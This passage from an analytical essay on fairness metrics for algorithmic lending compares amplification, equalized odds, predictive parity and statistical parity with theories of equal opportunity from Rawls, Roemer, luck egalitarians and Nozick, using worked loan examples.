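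The weaker version, which covers only approvals, allows amplification but doesn't require it. The original lender would close its gap, as before, if it dropped half of its A loans at random, but would widen the gap to 48 points if it dropped half of its B loans instead.

An earlier version of the paper, *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (2018), calls this metric "calibration" and rejects it for the same reason. The final version treats calibration separately, as the stricter requirement that a score be the correct probability in every group, and is slightly more favorable to it. Calibrated scores average to each group's base rate, so under WYSIWYG the difference between the groups' average scores equals the real gap.

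Lenders must either approve or reject each applicant, so they apply a cutoff to the scores, and the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose half of each group can repay. A model scores everyone in the first group 0.50. In the second group, it scores 98% of people 0.51 and the remaining 2%, all of whom would default, 0. Both sets of scores are calibrated, up to rounding, and their averages are equal. A lender with a cutoff of 0.505 would approve nearly all of the second group and nobody in the first.

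*Mind the Gap* (2024) approaches the same problem with causal methods. Under suitable causal assumptions, a protected characteristic influences the prediction score exactly as it influences the true outcome. An analyst can therefore distinguish between the disparity in a yes-or-no prediction that comes from the world and the disparity that the optimization procedure adds.

### The lenders compared

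The table shows how many points larger each lender's approval gap is than the real gap, under three beliefs about how much of the recorded 30-point gap is real.

| Lender | Approved (A / B) | Gap | All 30 real (WYSIWYG) | 15 real | None real (WAE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64 / 32 | 32 | 2 | 17 | 32 |
| TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2 in both groups | 56 / 38 | 18 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| TPR 0.8, FPR 0.4 in both groups | 64 / 52 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
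| Statistical parity | 32 / 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under WYSIWYG, the original model's excess is only two points, which seems very mild for a lender that approves 40% of A's defaulters and 11% of B's. The excess arises because the model approves 96 people when only 90 will repay. It makes about 1.07 approvals per repayer in each group, which widens a 30-point gap to 32. If it approved slightly fewer people, it could show no amplification and still have unequal false positive rates.

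A worse problem with the basic definition is that a lender could satisfy it by holding a lottery in each group, approving 60 people in A and 30 in B without looking at anyone's ability to repay. The lottery's approval gap is 30 points, so under WYSIWYG it does not amplify anything.

Yeom and Tschantz therefore add a stricter definition, which allows a gap only to the extent that the construct affects the decision. When the construct is whether someone can repay, the allowed gap is gap(Y′) multiplied by the difference in approval rates between everyone who can repay and everyone who can't. The lottery approves 50% of the people who can repay and 41% of those who can't, so its allowed gap is under 3 points and its actual gap of 30 is nearly all amplification. For the original lender, the rates are 80% and 22%. Its allowed gap is about 17.5 points, so it exceeds the limit by 14.5 points, compared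 with 2 under the looser definition.

Both pairings of belief and metric still hold after the change. Under WYSIWYG, a lender that meets equalized odds exactly meets the stricter limit in this example. The definition is less useful for a numerical construct, such as income, if the decision has a hard cutoff. The allowed gap then depends on how steeply the chance of approval rises with the construct. At a cutoff the slope is infinite, so no gap would count as amplification. Yeom and Tschantz suggest rescaling the construct to avoid this.

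### When part of the recorded gap is real

Neither extreme is likely to be true in practice. Yeom and Tschantz propose a family of beliefs in between, the α-hybrid worldviews, in which a fraction α of the recorded gap is real:

gap(Y′) = α × gap(Y)

The matching test is

gap(D) ≤ α × gap(Y)

If 60 people in A and 45 in B can repay, but the record shows 60 and 30, then α is 0.5 and the test allows a gap of 15 points. A perfect lender approves 60 and 45, a gap of exactly 15 points, and so passes. Each α motivates its own test because the right-hand side of the test equals the real gap by assumption.

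At α = 0 the test is statistical parity. At α = 1 it is weaker than equalized odds, because it limits only the total gap, not the error rates. The belief that α = 1 is also weaker than WYSIWYG, because a record could show a gap of the right size and still be inaccurate for many individuals.

What happens if the lender picks the wrong value? Suppose it uses α′ when the truth is α. If α′ is too low, construct accuracy can't exceed

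1 − ½(α − α′)*d*

where *d* is the recorded gap. The reason is simple. A lender that approves 45 people in a group where 60 can repay must wrongly refuse at least 15. More generally, the error rate in each group is at least the difference between the approval rate and the share who can repay, and across the two groups these differences add up to at least gap(Y′) − gap(D). With *d* = 0.3, a lender that uses 0.5 when the whole gap is real has a ceiling of 92.5%, or at least 15 wrong decisions among the 200 applicants.

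If α′ is too high, the lender can pass the test and still amplify the disparity. For example, setting α′ to 1 when only half the gap is real allows a disparity of 30 points, though only 15 are justified.

One mistake lowers accuracy and the other allows unjustified disparity, so comparing them takes a moral judgement as well as an estimate. The 85% accuracy ceiling for statistical parity is also a poor guide to how much accuracy a real lender would lose. If the record is accurate, the original lender's construct accuracy is 79%, already below that ceiling. Dropping half of its A loans at random to equalize approvals would lower it to 71%.

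Yeom and Tschantz sensibly want social research and public dialogue to settle the value of α, but a single number can't describe every kind of biased record. The hospital software's cost data, for example, understated how much sicker Black patients were. Correcting for that would need an α above 1, which the definition excludes. The test also ignores which group a gap favors, so a lender that approved 30 people in A and 60 in B would pass at α = 1 even if the record was accurate and favored A.

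### Why should a real difference justify a gap?

The whole argument depends on the premise that a gap in the construct justifies an equal gap in decisions. Yeom and Tschantz defend this premise by arguing that it is justifiable for a model to predict the construct correctly, and that a perfectly accurate model would reproduce the construct's gap. The same reasoning doesn't justify a larger gap in decisions.

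This shows that a gap larger than the real one needs some other justification, but not that the real gap is acceptable. The critic who accepts the record but blames past exclusion for group B's figure would object to the perfect lender as well, and she could not express her complaint through any value of α. If she redefined the construct as the ability people would have had under fair conditions, statistical parity would not reduce construct accuracy.

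The paper concedes that when a decision-maker is correcting a historical wrong, it may be fair to amplify a disparity that benefits an oppressed group. A carefully chosen construct can sometimes accommodate such a goal, but some goals, such as adequate representation of a group, don't correspond to any quality of an individual.

Avoiding amplification is also not enough for fairness. Suppose half of each group can repay, and a lender approves the people in A who can repay and the people in B who can't. Approval rates are equal and WAE is true, so the lender meets the metric that WAE motivates, but every decision about group B is wrong. Yeom and Tschantz give an example with this structure. They treat a failed test as a reason to investigate a model, and they offer no algorithm for removing amplification because they think it would treat the symptom instead of the cause.

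The step from WYSIWYG to equalized odds is also incomplete, because the two conditions show that a metric is suitable, not that it is the only suitable one. The α = 1 test satisfies both under WYSIWYG and is much less strict. For example, a lender that approves 30 repayers in A and nobody in B passes the α = 1 test, with a gap of exactly 30 points, but fails equalized odds, because half of A's repayers get loans and none of B's do. That is a good reason to prefer equalized odds, but it comes from a concern about how errors are distributed among people who deserve loans, not from the basic amplification criterion.

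### The case for predictive parity

Binns pairs calibration with WYSIWYG and would reject Yeom and Tschantz's verdict on it. By their account, he reasons that calibration ensures that no applicant gets a less favourable outcome than someone less qualified, provided the scores accurately describe how qualified each person is. His argument depends mostly on that condition, which calibration doesn't guarantee. A model that scores everyone in A 0.6 and everyone in B 0.3 is calibrated, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it refuses all 30 repayers in B and approves 40 defaulters in A.

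Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel have a better argument. They hold that the best decision rule applies a single risk cutoff to everyone, so that two applicants who each have a 55% chance of repaying get the same answer. This rule does not generally satisfy equalized odds. Dunkelau and Duong (2022) explain in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* that a single cutoff produces different error rates when the groups' risks have different distributions. To equalize the rates, a lender usually has to set a separate cutoff for each group, which means using group membership when making the decision, and the law may not allow that.

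The two sides also take different points of view. A loan officer wants to know how likely an approved applicant is to repay, and predictive parity compares that likelihood across groups. An applicant who would repay wants to know her chance of approval, which equalized odds compares across groups.

The 98-point example is weaker evidence against predictive parity than it first appears, because crude models can satisfy equalized odds too. A lottery that approves half of all applicants satisfies it perfectly, though it creates no gap in approvals, while the 98-point lender creates an enormous one. The example does show that predictive parity is not *sufficient* to prevent unfair treatment. But it favors equalized odds only if the gap in approvals is what should be limited, and a defender of the single cutoff would say that the goal is equal treatment at equal risk. Yeom and Tschantz allow for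 this reply by inviting future work to find a criterion and a worldview that together motivate predictive parity or calibration.

### From theorem to toolkit

A simplified version of the mapping has reached practitioners through AI Fairness 360, IBM's 2018 open-source library of fairness metrics and bias-reduction methods. The launch post, *Introducing AI Fairness 360*, refers anyone confused by the choice to separate guidance. *AI Fairness*, an IBM report on the toolkit by Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020), gives a rule for choosing among its 77 metrics, which is to use the statistical parity metrics under WAE and the equalized odds metrics under WYSIWYG. The report credits the worldviews to Friedler and colleagues.

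Those two recommendations agree with the theorems, but the rest of the guidance fits them less well. Mahoney and colleagues call the worldviews opposing, though a person can hold both or neither. They also place the remaining group metrics "in between", including the false discovery rate (1 − PPV) and the false omission rate (*r* in the identity above). Equalizing both makes the gap in approvals at least as large as the recorded gap, so these metrics don't sit between statistical parity and equalized odds in any useful sense. A practitioner who believed that half the recorded gap was real, and so chose from the "in between" metrics, could end up with more disparity than WYSIWYG would justify.

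The belief can also go unstated once a metric is in use. The average odds difference, one of the recommended metrics, averages the group differences in true and false positive rates. IBM's *Average odds difference metric*, a page of product documentation, labels a score above zero "Biased outcomes for reference group". The perfect lender approves 60 people in each group, but the record wrongly shows only 30 repayers in B. With A as the reference group, the lender's score is about +0.21, so by that label it is biased against A.

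The guidance is still in circulation, although little work is being done on the toolkit, which IBM moved to the Linux Foundation in July 2020. The toolkit's README still points to the guidance, according to *aif360*, its entry in the Ecosyste.ms index of open-source software. The entry lists more than 21,000 downloads in a month but only two code contributions in a year, and dates the latest code change to December 2024. Mahoney and colleagues recommend using several metrics and limit the toolkit to allocation and risk-assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes. Even for those problems, they call it a starting point for a broader discussion.

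Dunkelau and Duong apply the mapping to systems that predict which students will struggle, so that a university can offer them help. They choose WYSIWYG and therefore equalized odds. It is also a practical choice, because students didn't apply for anything and the best outcome for each of them is a correct prediction. If disadvantaged groups contain more students at risk, equalized odds also directs more help to those groups. Dunkelau and Duong expect this to narrow the difference between groups over time but not close it.

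Dunkelau and Duong's case for WYSIWYG is weaker. They accept that grading is biased, but argue that a student's early grades, once fixed, determine the final average, so differences in the record explain differences in the outcome. This argument works if the construct is the final recorded average, which might be the right choice for predicting who will qualify for a master's programme with a grade requirement. But they define the construct as free of discrimination, containing the grades students *should* have received. Under that definition, biased grading makes WYSIWYG false. WAE doesn't follow either, because students may really differ in preparation. The university would need an estimate of α, the hybrid view's parameter. Dunkelau and Duong mention that view only briefly, noting that the value of α would have to come from social research and public discourse.

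## Theories of equal opportunity and the differences they allow

Social research could in principle establish how much of a recorded gap is real, but not whether a lender may act on the real part. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls observed that people with opposed views of justice can all agree that institutions should make no "arbitrary distinctions" between persons, because each decides what is arbitrary by the principles they already hold. Nearly everyone would call it arbitrary to refuse a loan because of the applicant's race. A deprived upbringing is a harder case, because it can make someone less likely to repay.

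Suppose Rosa, an applicant from group B, grew up poor and left school at 16 to support her family. She now has irregular work and no savings. The bank's model estimates a 45% chance that she will repay, and nobody disputes the figure. On a $1,000 loan the bank earns $200 if the borrower repays and loses $300 if the borrower defaults, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 60%. Lending to Rosa would cost the bank $75 on average. Should it lend to her anyway, and if so, who should bear the $75 loss?

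Philosophers have mostly discussed such questions as questions of equality of opportunity. In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Equality of Opportunity*, Elford orders the theories by how many influences on a person's success they count as obstacles to a fair chance.

### Careers open to talents

Formal equality of opportunity, whose slogan is "careers open to talents", requires that anyone may apply for a desirable position and that the best-qualified applicant gets it. In an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Equality of Opportunity*, Richard Arneson applies this idea to banks, which he writes should consider applications from anyone and lend according to expected profit. On this view, the bank should consider Rosa's application and refuse it. A lottery among all applicants would violate formal equality because it ignores differences in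 merit that the bank could have measured.

Computer scientists usually translate formal equality as "fairness through blindness", which means removing race, sex and similar attributes from the data. The translation is imperfect because, if an accurate stereotype is the cheapest way to predict default, a bank that uses it is still judging applicants by expected profit. Arneson concludes that formal equality, as he defines it, would allow this even where the law forbids it. Elford notes that someone who values open competition for its own sake could condemn the practice because it puts some qualified people at a disadvantage.

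Blindness can also be too weak to ensure formal equality. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) argues that a test should be equally valid for every group. If expensive coaching inflates richer students' SAT scores, the test violates formal equality even when the college doesn't know who is rich. Rosa can't make this complaint, because her 45% is accurate.

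Bernard Williams described the classic counterexample to formal equality of opportunity in 1962. In a society that honours its warriors, only the wealthy could once become warriors. Reformers open the competition to everyone and select for physical strength, but the wealthy keep winning because the rest of the population is underfed. A defender of formal equality can correctly say that the poor fail because they are weak, and that strength is relevant to being a warrior, but this is unlikely to satisfy candidates who are weak because they are underfed.

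Arif Khan and colleagues call this the "before" problem. They also describe an "after" problem, which applies directly to credit. A formally fair lender sees a bad credit score and charges a very high rate. The borrower defaults because of the rate, her score falls, and her next loan is even more expensive. Eventually the difference in scores seems to explain the whole disparity, which hides the original injustice. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, writing about race and on-the-job training, calls this "discrimination laundering".

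The best defence of formal equality is that it is meant only as a rule for one decision, not as a complete theory of justice. Arif Khan and colleagues concede that a bank needs customers who will repay, not customers who would have repaid in luckier circumstances. A loan with a 55% chance of default may not help Rosa either. This is a reasonable defence of the bank, but it doesn't justify the society Rosa grew up in.

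### Rawls and the fair start

Rawls keeps formal equality and adds a condition on how people come to be qualified. Under his principle of fair equality of opportunity, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it "should have the same prospects of success", whatever class they were born into. If someone with Rosa's ability and ambition but from a rich family would now be a good credit risk, society has treated Rosa unjustly.

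That doesn't mean the bank should lend to her. Rawls's principle applies mainly to institutions such as schools, which could have given Rosa a fair start, and the injustice happened years before she applied. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* calls this the broad view of equal opportunity and notes that taxpayers bear its cost. It also describes a "middle view", on which decision-makers themselves should discount disadvantages caused by past injustice, at least at turning points such as college admission. On that view, the bank would pay the $75 or recover it from other borrowers.

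According to the chapter, the middle view, taken to its logical conclusion, could lead a bank to approve a large loan to someone who can't repay it. The economist John Roemer describes the disagreement over how far a decision-maker should go as one about when the competition starts. Most people would make allowances for the quality of an 18-year-old's school, but fewer would do so for a candidate for a senior job after twenty years of work, and Rosa could be at either stage.

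Critics of Rawls's principle often begin with the family, because fully satisfying the principle would require society to match every advantage that ambitious parents give their children. Rawls asked whether this meant abolishing the family, and admitted that equality of opportunity, taken by itself, "inclines in this direction". Arneson suggests a milder policy of spending far more on educating poor children and leaving parents alone. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, whom Elford discusses, distinguish activities necessary for family intimacy, such as bedtime stories, from those that aren't, such as expensive private schools.

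A deeper objection is that Rawls has no good reason to correct for class but not for talent. People don't choose their talents any more than they choose their parents, and Rawls agreed that anyone troubled by how social luck affects people's shares should be troubled by natural luck too. His defenders can reply that fair equality of opportunity only governs who gets the better positions. A separate principle limits how much better those positions may be, by requiring that inequalities benefit the worst off. So an untalented Rosa could not complain about losing a fair competition, but she might complain about how little the losers receive.

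### Luck, choice and rank

Luck egalitarians go further and object to any inequality that people's own responsible choices didn't produce. Ronald Dworkin drew their central distinction, between option luck and brute luck, in 1981. Option luck is "how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", such as buying a share that then rises. Brute luck is everything else, and his example is a falling meteorite that nobody could have predicted. G. A. Cohen, another leading defender, later called this ideal "socialist equality of opportunity". Dworkin came to reject the label "luck egalitarian" for his own theory.

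If Rosa had gambled away her savings, a luck egalitarian could leave her to live with the result. But her childhood was brute luck, so the disadvantage it caused is unfair. The theory may still not require the bank to lend to her. Elford explains that luck egalitarians care about how people's lives go overall, and can accept unequal chances of getting a particular job if overall prospects are equal. The same reasoning should apply to loans. Society could compensate Rosa with training or money, or pay the bank $75 to take the risk. If society did neither, the bank could still be entitled to refuse her.

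Leaving school at 16 was also, in a sense, Rosa's choice. In a similar case from Elford, Miriam takes a low-paid job instead of going to university because her mother urgently needs expensive medicine. University was not a reasonable option for her, so it is plausible to count her later disadvantage mostly as brute luck. Willingness to work hard raises the same difficulty, since it depends partly on upbringing and genes. If nobody is responsible for anything, luck egalitarianism requires equal outcomes for everyone.

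In Roemer's answer, a society first decides which circumstances people are not responsible for, and sorts the population into "types" that share them. It then measures effort by a person's rank *within* their type, which avoids dividing each person's life into choice and circumstance. The typical level of effort in a type reflects that type's circumstances, so no individual should gain or lose because of it.

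Suppose effort means the number of months, out of the last 24, in which someone paid every bill on time. Rosa managed 16, which puts her at the 80th centile among people with deprived upbringings. Paul also managed 16, but that puts him only at the 10th centile among people with comfortable upbringings, where the 80th centile is 23 months. Roemer would compare Rosa with someone from Paul's group who managed 23, and would aim to give those two the same prospects. Paul could therefore end up with worse prospects than Rosa, even though their records are identical.

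Ranking within types guarantees that every type has the same distribution of effort, so it is close to the moral reading of "we're all equal". The method also treats any circumstance that doesn't define a type as effort. If Paul missed payments because he was ill, and illness doesn't define a type, the method attributes the missed payments to low effort.

The most serious difficulty is that rank predicts performance poorly. Rosa ranks at the 80th centile, but her chance of repaying is still no higher than 45%. Arneson reports that Roemer himself raised a related problem: everyone, including the worst off, may benefit when society gives the best training to people with rare talents. Roemer can reply that equal opportunity is one part of justice and may give way to others. He also meant his method as a tool for public policy, where a government can decide to bear the cost.

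### The lender's right to refuse

For a libertarian, the bank owes Rosa nothing beyond respect for her rights. Robert Nozick defended this position in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held that a state is legitimate only if it confines itself to protecting life, liberty, property and contract. People may do as they like with what they legitimately own, provided they don't violate anyone's rights by force, theft, fraud or similar means. The bank's owners may lend to Rosa out of charity, but the state may not force them to, nor may it levy a tax to compensate her.

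By the same argument, a bank has the right to refuse Rosa because of her race. Nozick's defenders reply that people can have a right to do something wrong. They say a racist lender deserves criticism, but other people may not use force to stop him. Richard Epstein, a more practical libertarian, adds that prejudiced lenders will usually lose out to competitors, since a bank that turns away good borrowers gives up profit. This holds only for some kinds of discrimination. Arneson notes that relying on accurate stereotypes can be profitable, and that where customers or workers share a prejudice, firms profit by complying with it.

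Laws that enforced racial exclusion, such as those that kept black workers in the American South out of skilled jobs, violated rights by libertarian standards. If such laws impoverished Rosa's parents, a consistent libertarian should grant that the family suffered an injustice. Any claim would be against the people responsible, though, who may not include the bank.

Arif Khan and colleagues deny that libertarianism is a form of equal opportunity, because it equalizes nothing. Arneson allows a minimal reading in which everyone is equally free to make deals with willing partners. Under either view, a libertarian has no reason to hold that lenders have a duty to satisfy any fairness metric.

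### Effort as a variable

Economists had expressed some of these theories as equations before computer scientists took an interest in them. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) uses those equations to identify the moral assumptions behind common fairness metrics.

The economists' models have three main variables. Circumstance, *c*, covers everything for which a person is not accountable. Effort, *e*, covers everything for which she is, and despite the name it can include talent. Utility is how well she does under some policy φ. Let F^φ(· | *c*, *e*) be the distribution of utility among people with circumstance *c* and effort *e*. Rawlsian equality of opportunity then requires, for every effort level and every pair of circumstances *c* and *c′*,

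F^φ(· | *c*, *e*) = F^φ(· | *c′*, *e*)

The luck egalitarian version follows Roemer and replaces effort with π, a person's rank of effort among people in the same circumstance:

F^φ(· | *c*, π) = F^φ(· | *c′*, π)

Rosa and Paul should have the same prospects under the first equation, because both paid on time for 16 months. Under the second, Rosa should have the same prospects as the person who paid on time for 23 months.

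Heidari and colleagues treat a predictive model as the policy and a person's morally irrelevant features, such as race, as the circumstance. In place of effort they put *d*, the utility a person *should* receive given the things she is accountable for. If *a* is the utility she actually receives, then

*u* = *a* − *d*

is what the model's errors give her or take from her, and this is the quantity to equalize. Each metric corresponds to a choice of *d* and *a*. The last column of the table applies these choices to the original lender, which approved 64 people in group A and 32 in group B.

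| Metric | Deserved, *d* | Received, *a* | Theory | Result for the lender (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 1 for everyone | The decision | Rawlsian | *u* = −1 for 36% / 68% |
| Equalized odds | Repayment | The decision | Rawlsian | Repayers: *u* = −1 for 20% / 20%. Defaulters: *u* = +1 for 40% / 11.4% |
| Equal accuracy | 0 for everyone | 1 if the decision is wrong | Rawlsian | *u* = +1 for 28% / 14% |
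| Predictive parity, including refusals | The decision | Repayment | Luck egalitarian | Approved: *u* = −1 for 25% / 25%. Refused: *u* = +1 for 33% / 9% |

The row for equalized odds shows how the proofs work. If people deserve a loan exactly when they would repay it, a repayer has *d* = 1. She gets *u* = 0 if the lender approves her and −1 if it refuses her. The Rawlsian equation compares people with the same *d*, so the same share of repayers in each group must get −1, which means equal true positive rates. The lender meets this requirement, because it refuses 12 of 60 repayers in A and 6 of 30 in B. A defaulter has *d* = 0 and gets +1 if approved, so the equation also requires equal false positive rates. The lender fails this requirement, because it approves 16 of 40 defaulters in A and 8 of 70 in B.

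Under statistical parity everyone has *d* = 1, so repayers and defaulters are equally deserving and only the refusal rates matter. This is a much stronger premise than "we're all equal", which allows individuals to differ as long as groups don't. Someone can therefore support statistical parity without accepting the premise the mapping assigns to it.

The equalized-odds row is also less Rawlsian than its label suggests. With *d* set to repayment, a Rosa who would default is treated as comparable to a defaulter from a rich family, regardless of her upbringing. Rawls wanted people with the same talent and ambition to have the same prospects, but Rosa's ability to repay reflects her class as well as her talent. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes in the data may reflect past injustice, and write that anyone who uses equalized odds on these grounds should first check whether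 people with the same outcome are equally deserving.

Equal accuracy has an even less plausible basis, because it doesn't distinguish errors that help people from errors that hurt them. In the table, an applicant who would have repaid but was refused gets +1, and so does one who was approved but defaulted.

The predictive-parity row is odd in a similar way, because it treats repayment as the benefit and gives no value to the loan itself. A person who would have repaid but can't get a loan has *u* = +1, which treats the refusal as good luck. Heidari and colleagues offer a better example, in which an online course predicts whether each student is ready for an oral exam. The prediction is only advice, passing is the real benefit, and students are arguably responsible for how they studied, but few lenders could describe their decisions that way.

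The argument that predictive parity is luck egalitarian also has a gap. Roemer compares people at the same rank within their own type. The lender approves 64% of group A and 32% of group B, so the person in the middle of A's ranking gets a loan and the person in the middle of B's doesn't. Roemer would compare these two people. The proof instead treats "approved" and "refused" as the only two ranks, so it compares approved people in A with approved people in B. When approval rates differ, this drops the adjustment for circumstance that distinguishes Roemer's theory from Rawls's.

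The framework does better at explaining the impossibility theorems. Equalized odds rests on the premise that people with the same outcome are equally deserving, and predictive parity on the premise that people with the same prediction are. Heidari and colleagues argue that at most one of these premises is usually acceptable in a given setting, so a decision-maker seldom has a moral reason to want both metrics. They also warn that the wrong metric can be devastating for a disadvantaged group. Their evidence is a simulation that applies invented utility functions to crime data from 1,994 American communities, so it shows that such harm is possible but not that it is common.

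### Do the proofs replace the argument?

Arif Khan and colleagues agree that equal opportunity is the right framework but object to "the reduction of moral reasoning to mathematical proofs". They worry that the mathematics hides moral views that practitioners must be able to state and defend, often to people with no technical training. This is somewhat unfair to Heidari and colleagues, who spell out the premise behind each metric and insist that stakeholders should decide who is accountable for what. But the example of the refused repayer with *u* = +1 supports the objection. The algebra in that proof is correct, so someone who checked only the algebra could approve a loan system on a premise that no applicant would accept.

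Their own grouping starts from the doctrines. They match formal equality with blindness and tests of whether a measure is equally valid for every group. They match Rawls's doctrine with statistical parity and equalized odds, assuming that talent and motivation are equally distributed across groups. Roemer's ranking represents luck egalitarianism. The assumption about talent supports statistical parity, because equally talented groups should succeed at equal rates. It gives less support to equalized odds, which allowed the lender to approve 64 people in one group and 52 in the other. The textbook chapter pairs the metrics differently again, treating statistical parity as a rough counterpart of the broad view and equal error rates as a rough counterpart of the middle view.

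Arif Khan and colleagues then reject the attempt to separate effort from circumstance. A child from a circus family becomes an acrobat because her parents trained her and she practised, and each made the other more effective. They propose leaving qualifications unadjusted and asking how far a decision should reward existing skills and how far it should give people a chance to develop new ones. A law firm that hires trainee staff could set a minimum qualification and hold a lottery for interviews among everyone who meets it. College admission should lean towards developing new skills, because education exists to build them, and Roemer's ranking is useful there.

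They put loans near the formal end, since a bank's main concern is whether the applicant will repay. They add that a systematic disparity in lending would violate formal equality, because it would mean the bank's test of applicants was inaccurate. That doesn't follow, because even a perfectly accurate test produces a disparity when the groups differ in ability to repay.

Their placement of loans is also hard to reconcile with their own example of the "after" problem, where bad credit leads to worse loans and then to worse credit. A loan can help someone build qualifications, much as a first job can. The law firm's lottery wouldn't help Rosa, who is below the bank's minimum. A $100 loan might help by giving her a chance to improve her record, and at the same odds it would cost the bank $7.50 on average.

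## Whether unjust causes require equal outcomes

Rosa's estimated 45% chance of repaying was accurate, and it would count as a result of injustice under several theories of equal opportunity. Writers on fairness often reason that if injustice caused a difference between groups, decisions should satisfy statistical parity. Binns's table, for example, pairs "unjust structures" with statistical parity. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) give this rule the best defence they can, then argue that some unjust differences don't call for parity and that parity can be right where there was no injustice.

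### Innate potential as a separate stage

Friedler and colleagues' chain begins with the construct, such as an applicant's ability to sell. Hertweck and colleagues add an earlier stage, innate potential, which is what a person's endowments at conception would allow them to become. They mean conception rather than birth because social conditions already affect a fetus. The idea comes from Rawls, who thought of native endowments as possibilities that need education, encouragement and luck to develop. Someone may be born outgoing, learn to sell through schooling and internships, and then convey only part of that skill on a CV.

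The extra stage splits "we're all equal" into two beliefs. Equality of potential means that groups start life with the same endowments. Equality of present ability means that groups are equally capable now, even if their records differ. A person can hold one, both or neither. For example, someone who thinks bad schools have held back an equally talented group believes in equal potential but not equal present ability.

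Group differences can now arise between ability and the record, which is measurement bias, or between potential and ability, which is life's bias. Life's bias occurs when people of equal potential live under different conditions. The word "bias" is misleading here because Hertweck and colleagues use "life's bias" for both just and unjust differences.

Binns's hypothetical loan case, which draws on an 11% disparity between men and women in a set of German credit records, includes examples of both measurement bias and life's bias. Suppose 60 of every 100 men and 48 of every 100 women have a record of repaying on time. In the version with the lenient clerks, who overlooked late payments by 12 of those men, the gap is measurement bias, and the bank can achieve statistical parity without losing accuracy. In the version with the single mothers, the record is accurate and the gap is life's bias,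 so parity forces the bank to make at least 12 mistakes.

The bank can't tell from the record alone which version is true, and would have to find out how its clerks had kept it. In the experiments of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), measurement bias and historical bias, which is close to unjust life's bias, produced very similar patterns in the observable data but required different remedies.

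### The argument from responsibility

Friedler and colleagues recommend statistical parity when measurement is biased and groups are equal in present ability. Hertweck and colleagues point out that the reasons given for this are mathematical. They show that parity keeps decisions from widening the distance between groups, but not why widening it would be wrong. To supply a moral reason, Hertweck and colleagues borrow Binns's appeal to responsibility, which gives the following argument:

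1. It is unfair for people to bear costs because of factors for which they are not responsible.
2. Nobody is responsible for the errors that others make in measuring them.
3. Nobody is responsible for the circumstances of their birth and upbringing, which shape their abilities.
4. So decisions should remove the effects of life's bias as well as those of measurement bias.
5. If groups have equal potential, nothing then remains to separate them, and decisions should satisfy statistical parity.

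The argument's analogy is imperfect because, as Hertweck and colleagues note, measurement bias is also objectionable on grounds of merit. If two employees contribute equally but a manager's error gives only one of them a bonus, the other deserved it just as much. An employee who is less productive because of poor schooling can't make the same claim. Someone who thinks jobs and loans should go by merit can therefore accept correcting for measurement bias but not for the effects of poor schooling.

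Step 4 also goes too far, because abilities partly reflect people's choices and few theories of justice treat every difference that arises after birth as unjust. Hertweck and colleagues therefore limit the correction to *unjust* life's bias. Theories differ on what is unjust, since luck egalitarians object to unchosen disadvantages that Rawls would allow. The two views often agree in practice, and Hertweck and colleagues think American society today is very unjust under both.

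Can life's bias between whole groups ever be just? Individuals make different choices, but if two groups have equal potential and one makes worse choices on average, something must have caused the difference, and the group's members are presumably not responsible for it. Hertweck and colleagues reply with two examples.

Reading bedtime stories to children may raise their IQ, and the habit may be more common in some cultures than in others. Some philosophers hold that the resulting inequality is never unjust.

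The other example is a genetic disease that is common in one population because a few of its founders carried the gene. A luck egalitarian would call it just for the state to spend more on check-ups and treatment for that population, because the spending reduces an inequality that nobody chose. If everyone had started with equal potential, giving one group better conditions in this way would create an inequality.

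Neither example restricts the rule much. The disease case drops the assumption of equal potential, so the rule wouldn't have applied to it anyway. The bedtime-stories case will persuade only people who already reject luck egalitarianism. A luck egalitarian who believes in equal potential can still regard almost every group difference as unjust.

The final version of the rule requires statistical parity if and only if groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias. To simplify the test, Hertweck and colleagues set measurement bias aside and call the remaining worldview "We're All Equal But There Is Injustice". It would fit a company where applicants from one group were born with as much talent for sales as anyone else, but had to take odd jobs while richer applicants did unpaid internships.

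The rule doesn't account for how much of a gap is unjust. Suppose the company finds a 30-point gap in ability, of which 10 points come from the internships and 20 from an innocent cause. The rule requires parity, which closes the whole gap, although only a third of it is unjust.

### Statistical bias and societal bias

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) divides biased data in a similar way. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is. For example, a credit record that counts only loans from formal banks understates how reliably people repay in immigrant communities that lend informally. Societal bias is a mismatch between the world as it is and the world as it should and could be. Perfectly measured crime data would contain no statistical bias, but Mitchell and colleagues would still call them biased in a normative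 sense, because crime rates reflect objectionable social structures, including decisions about what to define as a crime.

Hertweck and colleagues equate statistical bias with measurement bias, which is nearly right, though Mitchell and colleagues also include unrepresentative samples, such as data on only the borrowers a bank approved. Societal bias and life's bias differ more than those two do, because societal bias implies a judgment about how the world should be, whereas life's bias is only a description. The extra spending on the genetic disease is life's bias without societal bias. Two people can also agree that bedtime stories cause life's bias but disagree about whether the result is unjust, and calling it "societal" bias would obscure what they agree on.

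*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) concludes from this distinction that designers should remove statistical bias from the prediction, but leave societal bias in it and correct for that bias in the decision. On this view, the bank's model should estimate a single mother's real chance of repaying, and the bank should then decide what to do about it. If a designer quietly raised the estimate, neither the mother nor the bank would know how likely she was to fall behind.

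### A disorder that injustice causes

Hertweck and colleagues imagine a congenital disorder to show that injustice doesn't always call for parity. The disorder causes great pain and drastically shortens life. Everyone has the same underlying risk, so groups have equal potential, but certain pollutants raise a child's risk if the mother breathes them during pregnancy. Employers discriminate against women in the green group, so these women can afford homes only near the chemical factories that emit the pollutants. Their children have the disorder more often than children in the orange group, and that difference is unjust under almost any theory of justice.

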